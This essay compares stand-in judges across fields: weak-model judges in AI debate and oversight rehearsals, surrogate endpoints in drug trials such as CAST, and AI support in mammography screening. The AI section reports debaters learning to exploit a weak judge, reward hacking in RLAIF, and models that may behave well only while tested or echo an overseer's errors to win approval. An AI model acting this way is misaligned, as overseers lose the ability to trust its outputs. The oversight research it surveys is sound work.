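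Carro and colleagues ran a new experiment with both human and weak-model judges, so it tests whether a weak model can stand in for a human in a rehearsal. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known topic in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one side, and chose again. A total of 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment.

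| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people is probably smaller than the 16 points in the first row. That group started about ten points below the others, most likely by chance, so its accuracy would have tended to rise on a second answer anyway. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction. The average gain across all three groups is about ten points. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor overseer, since guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's answers,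 weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues think the models, unlike the people, had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so debate could add little and could easily confuse them. Whatever the cause, a judge that starts at 85% and gets worse is a bad stand-in for a person who starts near 50% and improves. The problem extends beyond debate, because Burns and colleagues and many others use a small model in the human's role. Results from such rehearsals could be too pessimistic about people as well as too optimistic. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them.

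Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges, instructing each judge to start from a right or a wrong belief. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and letting the judges discuss the debate helped only when they were different models. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges drawn from several models discussed the debate without having to agree.

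*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed record. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, an equally strong critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither side had to defend a position it didn't hold. The table gives the gain in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the arguments.

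| Strong model, judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

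Debate helped in three of the five pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

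Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. That may not hold in training, where the judge's verdicts become the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). With a deliberately weakened judge, training went best when the judge read an answer, a critique and a rebuttal, and worst when it read only the answer. The rebuttal almost made up for the weaker judge but gave no advantage with the standard one. Training also puts the judge under optimisation pressure. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters trained with a weaker judge solved more mathematics problems but also learned to exploit the judge.

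### From the rehearsal to the real case

Cotra argues that if the same tools let non-experts match experts in several subjects and at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect those tools to fail when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

This is plausible for small steps, but the trends over larger ones differ. As students grew relative to a fixed supervisor, the PGR rose on language questions and fell on chess. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) with four oversight games, in which every method worked less often as the overseen system became stronger. Burns and colleagues found that breaking a large step into small ones, as in the chain of chess models, helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences.

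Burns and colleagues also list two ways their rehearsal may be too easy. The first is that a future model might copy its overseer's mistakes more readily. Models trained on human writing become good at predicting what people will say, including their errors. If people train one of these models on their own judgements, it may learn to give the answer a person would approve instead of the best answer it has. The student models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models.

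Burns and colleagues reply in part that larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. This shows that copying doesn't automatically get worse with size, but the result covers only errors that the students had never learned to predict, and it leaves open what happens with human errors, which are the ones at issue. Burns and colleagues suggest a better test in which eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models.

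The second worry is leakage. Today's models are trained on text that contains questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers, so a few weak labels may be enough to get a model to produce those answers. No training text would contain answers beyond human ability. Bowman and colleagues make the same point about their multiple-choice questions.

To test this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a student model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. But people can also recognise objects in photographs, so the student's knowledge was still of a kind that humans have.

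A model might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Cotra says she is very uncertain how much near-term work would help with this. She expects milder forms of such deceit to appear first, while researchers can still study them safely, and thinks a significant part of the risk comes from more ordinary failures. Debate gives researchers some practice with deceit, because one side often has to argue for a falsehood as well as it can. But a debater with an assigned falsehood is easier to plan for than a system that chooses where to mislead, so Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about the average case, not the worst.

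The most serious difficulty may be that researchers use correct answers in these rehearsals for more than the final scoring. Calculating the PGR requires a ceiling model trained on correct answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic evaluates solutions better than the judge does before relying on debate, and this check also requires problems with known answers. Most importantly, researchers need correct answers to choose a method. The confidence term was the best remedy on one set of language tasks but worse than no remedy on another, and an overseer without correct answers could not have known which case applied.

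Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by developing their methods without GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks. A stricter rehearsal would settle on a method using one kind of task, apply it once to a different kind, and only then check the results against the correct answers. It could also use warning signs that can be spotted without knowing the correct answers. For example, in the two pairings where debate failed, anyone reading the transcripts could have seen that the judge had begun to repeat the critic's argument instead of checking it.

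## Surrogate endpoints in place of patient outcomes

The overseer of a system beyond human judgement may never learn the correct answer, but a doctor who tests a heart drug eventually will, because the patients live or die. This can take years, however, and most patients in a trial survive whichever treatment they receive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as a laboratory value or the size of a tumour on a scan. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, define a *clinical endpoint* as a measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that substitutes for it and should predict benefit or harm.

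Using a surrogate endpoint can make a trial much smaller and shorter. Suppose doctors expect a drug to cut deaths within a year from 5.2% to 2.8%, and to cut the share of patients with frequent irregular heartbeats from 40% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on deaths, they need about 1,000 patients on the drug, 1,000 on a placebo, and a year of follow-up. To detect the effect on heartbeats with the same probability, they need only about 30 patients in each group and a day of heart recordings.

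### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors could suppress these beats with two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the drugs had also become very popular for suppressing extra beats that seemed benign. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

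Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

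Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that this succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Judged by the surrogate, treatment had therefore already succeeded in everyone who entered the main trial. The table shows outcomes after an average of ten months for the patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo.

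| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so even its lowest value meant 60% more deaths. The trial stopped both drugs in April 1989.

In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs had increased the deaths that doctors hoped to prevent. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both groups, so these milder events did not reveal the danger. The investigators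 could not explain why the drugs were lethal.

The trial continued with moricizine, which had not shown clear harm. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not. The investigators stopped that trial early too. Patients who continued taking moricizine did no better than those on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests with moricizine and 42 with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

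These results apply to people with few symptoms after a heart attack. The FDA continued to allow encainide and flecainide for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, where the balance of risks may differ.

### How a better marker can go with more deaths

The drug in the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of patients with the arrhythmia die within a year, and 2% of those without it. If 40% of patients have the arrhythmia, the overall death rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. A drug that reduces the share with the arrhythmia to 10% should lower the death rate to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. But suppose the drug also damages the heart in another way, adding five percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

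| Per 1,000 patients | Deaths with arrhythmia | Deaths without arrhythmia | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40 of 400 | 12 of 600 | 52 |
| Drug, as predicted | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 28 |
| Drug, with direct harm | 15 of 100 | 63 of 900 | 78 |

The drug works exactly as intended on the arrhythmia, yet deaths rise by half. Among patients on the drug, too, those who still have the arrhythmia die about twice as often as those who don't (15% compared with 7%). A researcher who checked only whether the arrhythmia predicts death would find that it does, with or without the drug.

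Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values of S and Y being better. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox using average causal effects (ACE):

ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(Z → Y) < 0

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paradox is defined in terms of causal effects, so it can occur even when the surrogate influences the outcome. Overoptimising against a reward model has a similar result, in that the score rises while quality falls, but a drug can cause the paradox without anyone searching for high scores.

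*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. One is whether the treatment might harm patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Another is whether something else might cause both a bad surrogate and a bad outcome. For example, a badly scarred heart might produce extra beats and also be likely to fail. Suppressing the beats would then leave the scar and the risk unchanged.

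VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose lower blood pressure reduces the risk of death by 2 percentage points in 800 sturdy patients but raises it by 3 percentage points in 200 frail ones. Lowering everyone's pressure would prevent 16 deaths and cause 6, so it helps on average. But a drug that lowers pressure only in the frail patients would cause 6 deaths and prevent none, even though it has no hidden side effect and blood pressure does affect survival.

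Answering these questions takes judgement, and people may prefer not to ask them. The FDA had already recognised in its labelling for encainide and flecainide that the drugs could worsen some rhythm problems, which should have prompted doctors to ask about direct harm. Maloney writes that advertisements in medical journals had played down this risk.

### Prentice's criteria

In the year that CAST stopped the two drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out the criteria derived from this definition as four conditions. In simplified notation, where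 P(Y | S) is the distribution of the outcome among patients with a given surrogate value, they are:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y)
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The fourth condition matters most. The drug in the example meets the first three but fails this one, since patients with the same heartbeat are five percentage points more likely to die if they took the drug. Prentice wrote the condition in terms of the death rate λ at each moment t, as λ(t; S(t), Z) = λ(t; S(t)), where S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that moment and Z is the treatment.

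A surrogate can be valid for some treatments but not others. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A tumour's response to treatment can stand in for survival only if the treatments don't also affect survival in other ways, such as through life-threatening side effects. A surrogate's declared population must therefore specify treatments as well as patients.

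The main objection is that the fourth condition is nearly impossible to verify. It requires proof that no effect remains after accounting for the surrogate, and a test that finds no significant effect doesn't provide that proof. In a trial with 730 patients in each group and death rates like those in the example, the margin of error on any remaining effect would be about two percentage points, nearly as large as the drug's whole predicted benefit of 2.4 points. Researchers can at best show that the remaining harm is smaller than some limit chosen in advance, known in other trials as a non-inferiority margin.

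Verifying the condition also requires data on the true outcome, and researchers who have those data no longer need the surrogate to judge the drug they tested. Verification is useful only if the surrogate also works for later drugs. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept. He cited a large trial in which changes in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

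One early attempt to make the fourth condition less absolute was to calculate the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = (β − β_S) / β

Here β is the treatment's total effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Although it is called a proportion, this quantity can be negative or exceed 100%. In the example, the total effect is 2.6 extra points of risk and the remaining effect is 5, so the surrogate "explains" −92% of the effect. In real data, Molenberghs and colleagues got 134% for ovarian cancer and 51% for colorectal cancer, where the confidence interval ran from −497% to 599%.

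Avoiding the paradox requires less than Prentice's fourth condition. According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), three conditions are enough: better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, and treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The third condition allows a treatment to have extra benefit that the surrogate misses but not extra harm, and ruling out that harm still requires data on outcomes.

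### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, took a different approach. Someone deciding whether to approve a drug wants to know whether its effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. That is a question about trials, and a single trial provides only one data point. Their method therefore combines many trials, or many hospitals within a trial. For each one, it estimates the effect on the surrogate, α, and the effect on the outcome, β, and then fits a line. In its simplest form this is

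β = θ₀ + θ₁α + error

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, and 0 if it doesn't predict it at all. A patient-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients, after adjusting for treatment and trial. Molenberghs and colleagues applied the method to several diseases.

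| Disease | Surrogate → outcome | Units compared | Patient-level R² | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies → survival | 50, from 4 trials | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Colorectal cancer | The same → survival | 68, from 2 trials | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macular degeneration (an eye disease) | Vision at 6 months → vision at 1 year | 36, from 1 trial | 0.48 | 0.69 |
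| Schizophrenia | Symptom score → doctor's overall rating | 138, from 5 trials | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The same surrogate did very well in ovarian cancer and poorly in colorectal cancer, so success with one disease is weak evidence about another. Even in ovarian cancer it had little practical value, because the disease could take years to progress and death usually followed within months. A trial that waited for progression instead of death would finish only slightly sooner.

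Most of the units were hospitals or individual doctors, not whole trials, and some had only two patients. In such a small group, one patient who happens to do well improves the group's results on both the surrogate and the outcome, which makes the two effects look related even if they aren't. A model that analyses all the data together can allow for this, but Weir and Taylor report that it required so much computation that a simpler two-step version was preferable. Molenberghs and colleagues note that the two-step version does not automatically allow for errors in the estimated effects.

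Regulators also need to know how large an effect on the surrogate is large enough. Some agencies, including Germany's institute for assessing health care, use fixed cut-offs for how strong the relationship must be. An alternative is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can confidently predict any benefit to patients. Suppose past trials of heart drugs fit the line

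deaths prevented per 100 patients = 0.08 × fall in arrhythmia (in points) − 0.5

and the result for a new drug is within 1.5 deaths of the line 95% of the time. To be confident of preventing any deaths, a drug must reduce arrhythmia by at least 25 points, because 0.08 × 25 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

The drug in the earlier example reduces arrhythmia by 30 points, so it passes. The line predicts that it will prevent 1.9 deaths per 100 patients, with a range of 0.4 to 3.4, but it instead causes 2.6 deaths per 100. The prediction was sound for drugs like those in the past trials, but none of those drugs had this one's side effect. In the ovarian cancer data, every trial compared the same two drug combinations, so even a trial-level R² of 0.94 is weak evidence about a drug that works differently.

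### Cancer drugs with accelerated approval

US law lets the FDA approve some drugs before anyone has shown that they help patients feel better or live longer. Under this *accelerated approval*, a drug for an unmet medical need must change a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*). This requirement is much weaker than Prentice's, so the company has to run further trials to confirm the benefit after the drug goes on sale.

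Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drug approvals, each for a particular use and granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years. The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years* reports that 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. Liu and colleagues found that the confirmatory trials for another 41% showed neither benefit. Results for the remaining 15% were not yet available.

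The surrogates may have been wrong less than 41% of the time, because patients whose cancer grows during a trial often switch to the new drug, which can hide a real gain in survival, and a small trial can miss a modest gain. A patient with no other treatment may also reasonably choose a drug with an even chance of helping. But that patient should know the odds, and a shrinking tumour on a scan can easily be mistaken for proof that the drug helps.

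Even after confirmatory trials, regular approval often did not rest on patient outcomes. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22% of the 46 approvals, and that trials were still running for 15%. The other 29 or so had become regular approvals, but only 20 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so at least 9 received regular approval without one. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions to regular approval and found that 29 again relied on a surrogate. A company might, for example, win accelerated approval because tumours shrink and regular approval because they take longer to grow back.

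The FDA has become quicker to remove drugs that fail. Between 2013 and 2017, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, though the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug is approved. Starting the trial early matters because patients are less willing to risk receiving a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. Companies must also report on their trials' progress every 180 days. An FDA spokesperson quoted in Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes also allow the agency to withdraw approvals more quickly. The new rules came too late to affect most of the drugs that Liu and colleagues studied.

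### The Animal Rule

For some drugs, no confirmatory trial is possible. Nobody may infect volunteers with smallpox or expose them to nerve gas to see whether a treatment saves them. Since 2002 the FDA's Animal Rule has allowed animal experiments to replace human evidence that such a drug works. It applies only when human trials would be unethical, studies of accidental or hostile exposures are not feasible, and the drug cannot qualify for approval in another way. The experiments must meet four conditions:

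- Scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or disease causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is known to predict it well enough.
- The experiment measures something clearly related to the desired benefit in people, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
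- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and people make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

The first condition addresses the gap that CAST exposed, since doctors knew the drug changed a marker but knew little about what else it did. The third rules out a laboratory value with no clear link to survival. The company must still test the drug's safety in people, usually healthy volunteers.

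In 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox under this rule. The smallpox virus now exists only in laboratories and doesn't reliably cause a similar disease in animals. Researchers therefore infected monkeys with the monkeypox virus and rabbits with the rabbitpox virus. Most or all of the untreated animals died, while most of those given an effective dose survived. Several hundred healthy people then took the drug in a safety trial. The company chose a human dose that produced higher blood levels of the drug than those that had protected the animals. The evidence that the drug would work against smallpox in people therefore comes from animals, related viruses and blood levels of the drug.

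Trials in patients with mpox, the disease that the monkeypox virus causes in people, provided a partial check. In 2024 a trial of almost 600 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that skin lesions healed no faster with tecovirimat than with a placebo. An international trial in adults with milder disease also found no faster healing. These results weaken the case for tecovirimat but don't refute it, because researchers had treated the monkeys within days of infection and counted deaths, whereas the mpox patients already had symptoms and few died in either group. Whether tecovirimat would save people with smallpox remains unknown, and the rule requires the company to study it in patients if an outbreak makes that possible.

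## An AI system in place of the second radiologist

A breast-screening programme discovers many of its mistakes within two years, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a smallpox drug works in people. Some women whose mammogram (a breast X-ray) looked normal develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. These *interval cancers* let researchers test a substitute reader by what later happens to the women, as well as by how often it agrees with the reader it replaces.

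European programmes normally have two radiologists examine each mammogram and recall women for more tests if the images look suspicious. This *double reading* catches some cancers that a single reader would miss. But according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, programmes already lack radiologists, who interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. Guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women will add to the work. Because of this shortage, the second radiologist is the unavailable judge in this case.

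### How the software chose between one reader and two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested an AI substitute for the second radiologist on nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

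The software also helped the remaining radiologists, who could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they read the images first and then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious spots. About 92% of the women in the AI group had only one reader. The other 8% had two, either because their score was 10 or because the software had produced no score.

After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported or double reading. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. Otherwise, the better readers might have read mostly for one group.

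The table combines these results with the final results on interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
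| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers with only 7 more false alarms, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The detection rate was 29% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%.

Removing a reader can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the software's scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which the software acted more like a second reader. One radiologist read the images, and the software could send suspicious cases for further review. Detection was only 4–5% higher than with double reading, though the studies also used different software. MASAI therefore tested a new way of working rather than just the replacement of one radiologist with software.

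The remaining radiologists also kept false alarms down. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, raising the total by more than a third.

### Choosing the largest acceptable loss

MASAI's main question was whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The trial was designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that a substitute is not worse than the original by more than a set amount. Researchers set that amount, the largest loss they would accept, before they see the results, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

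The MASAI researchers chose a margin that allowed the rate of interval cancers to be up to 20% higher with AI than with double reading. Based on the rate in the double-reading group, that would allow about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women, or one for every 2,800 screened.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Their ratio is 0.88. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a ratio of two rare events is

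ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. With 82 and 93, this gives 0.65 to 1.18, the same interval that Gommers and colleagues report. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed.

The trial passed narrowly. By the same calculation, it would have failed with 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, because the upper limit would have risen to 1.21. It would also have failed with 93 in each group, which would have given an upper limit of 1.33. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial had so few interval cancers that the AI group needed somewhat fewer than the double-reading group to show that the software was not much worse.

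The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). Finding no significant difference is a much weaker claim than non-inferiority, because a small trial can easily miss a large loss. The table compares MASAI with two invented trials that use the same margin.

| Trial | Interval cancers, AI and double reading | Ratio (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
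| MASAI | 82 and 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | No | Yes |
| A tenth of the size | 9 and 9 | 1.00 (0.40–2.52) | No | No |
| Twenty times the size | 2,046 and 1,860 | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | Yes, AI is worse | Yes |

The small trial finds no difference, but it can't rule out that the software leads to two and a half times as many interval cancers. The large trial shows that the software is worse, though by less than the margin.

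Non-inferiority also doesn't show that the software reduced interval cancers, which would require the whole confidence interval to be below 1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, therefore calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

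The margin is a value judgement about how many late diagnoses are acceptable in exchange for easing the shortage of radiologists. It also depends on how large a trial researchers can afford. A stricter margin of 10% would have required nearly four times as many women.

### Why agreement with the missing reader is not enough

Software that agreed perfectly with the second radiologist would also repeat that radiologist's many mistakes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. In MASAI, double reading found 262 (74%) of the roughly 355 cancers known by the end of follow-up. An agreement test would mark the software wrong for flagging any of the other 26%.

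Interval cancers avoid this problem because neither the software nor the radiologists decide which women later fall ill. Interval cancers also measure the effect of the whole new procedure, including how the remaining radiologist responds to the scores. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, and an agreement test on stored images would not detect that.

But interval cancers are only a rough measure of how well someone reads mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Many of those 82 women's tumours may have been invisible or not yet present at screening.

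If the share were the same in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group would have been visible at screening. With the 19 extra cases that the margin allowed, readers would have overlooked about two-thirds more visible cancers than with double reading. A margin that sounds small in terms of interval cancers can therefore allow a large decline in the quality of reading.

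Interval cancer counts also provide little evidence about whether the extra cancers found at screening needed treatment. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, with a margin of error of about 26. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later than that or never. Finding a dangerous cancer a few years early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm, known as *overdiagnosis*, leads to needless treatment.

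The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections are useful. Small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes made up much of the increase, and early treatment could help these women. Each group had 3 of the least aggressive *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If the extra detections are useful, Hernström and colleagues expect fewer advanced cancers in the next screening round, but checking this needs longer follow-up.

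### Other software and other screening programmes

MASAI's result applies to one version of one program, with mammography machines from a single manufacturer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on Norwegian images. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would halve the share of these cancers that go to a single reader. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore improve the triage without improving the outcome that MASAI measured.

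The results also depend on who was screened and who read the images. Swedish radiologists recall only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards, and nearly all the radiologists in the trial had more than five years' experience. The trial did not record ethnicity. In a country with less experienced radiologists or a higher recall rate, the same software might find more cancers or raise more false alarms.

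A substitute can also do worse on one kind of case while doing better overall. AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and a retrospective study did not find that these cancers receive low AI scores.

Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial provides no evidence about letting software clear low-risk women alone, which would save far more work. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, quotes the trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying only that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

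### When the original loses skill

The remaining radiologist is also the backup if the software fails. When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations in MASAI, radiologists read them in the usual way. This backup works only as long as radiologists can still read well without the software.

The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The date then determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

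| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms also did worse when they expected AI support.

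The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this extra workload might explain the result. The patients also differed between the two periods, although adjusting for age and sex left the effect about the same.

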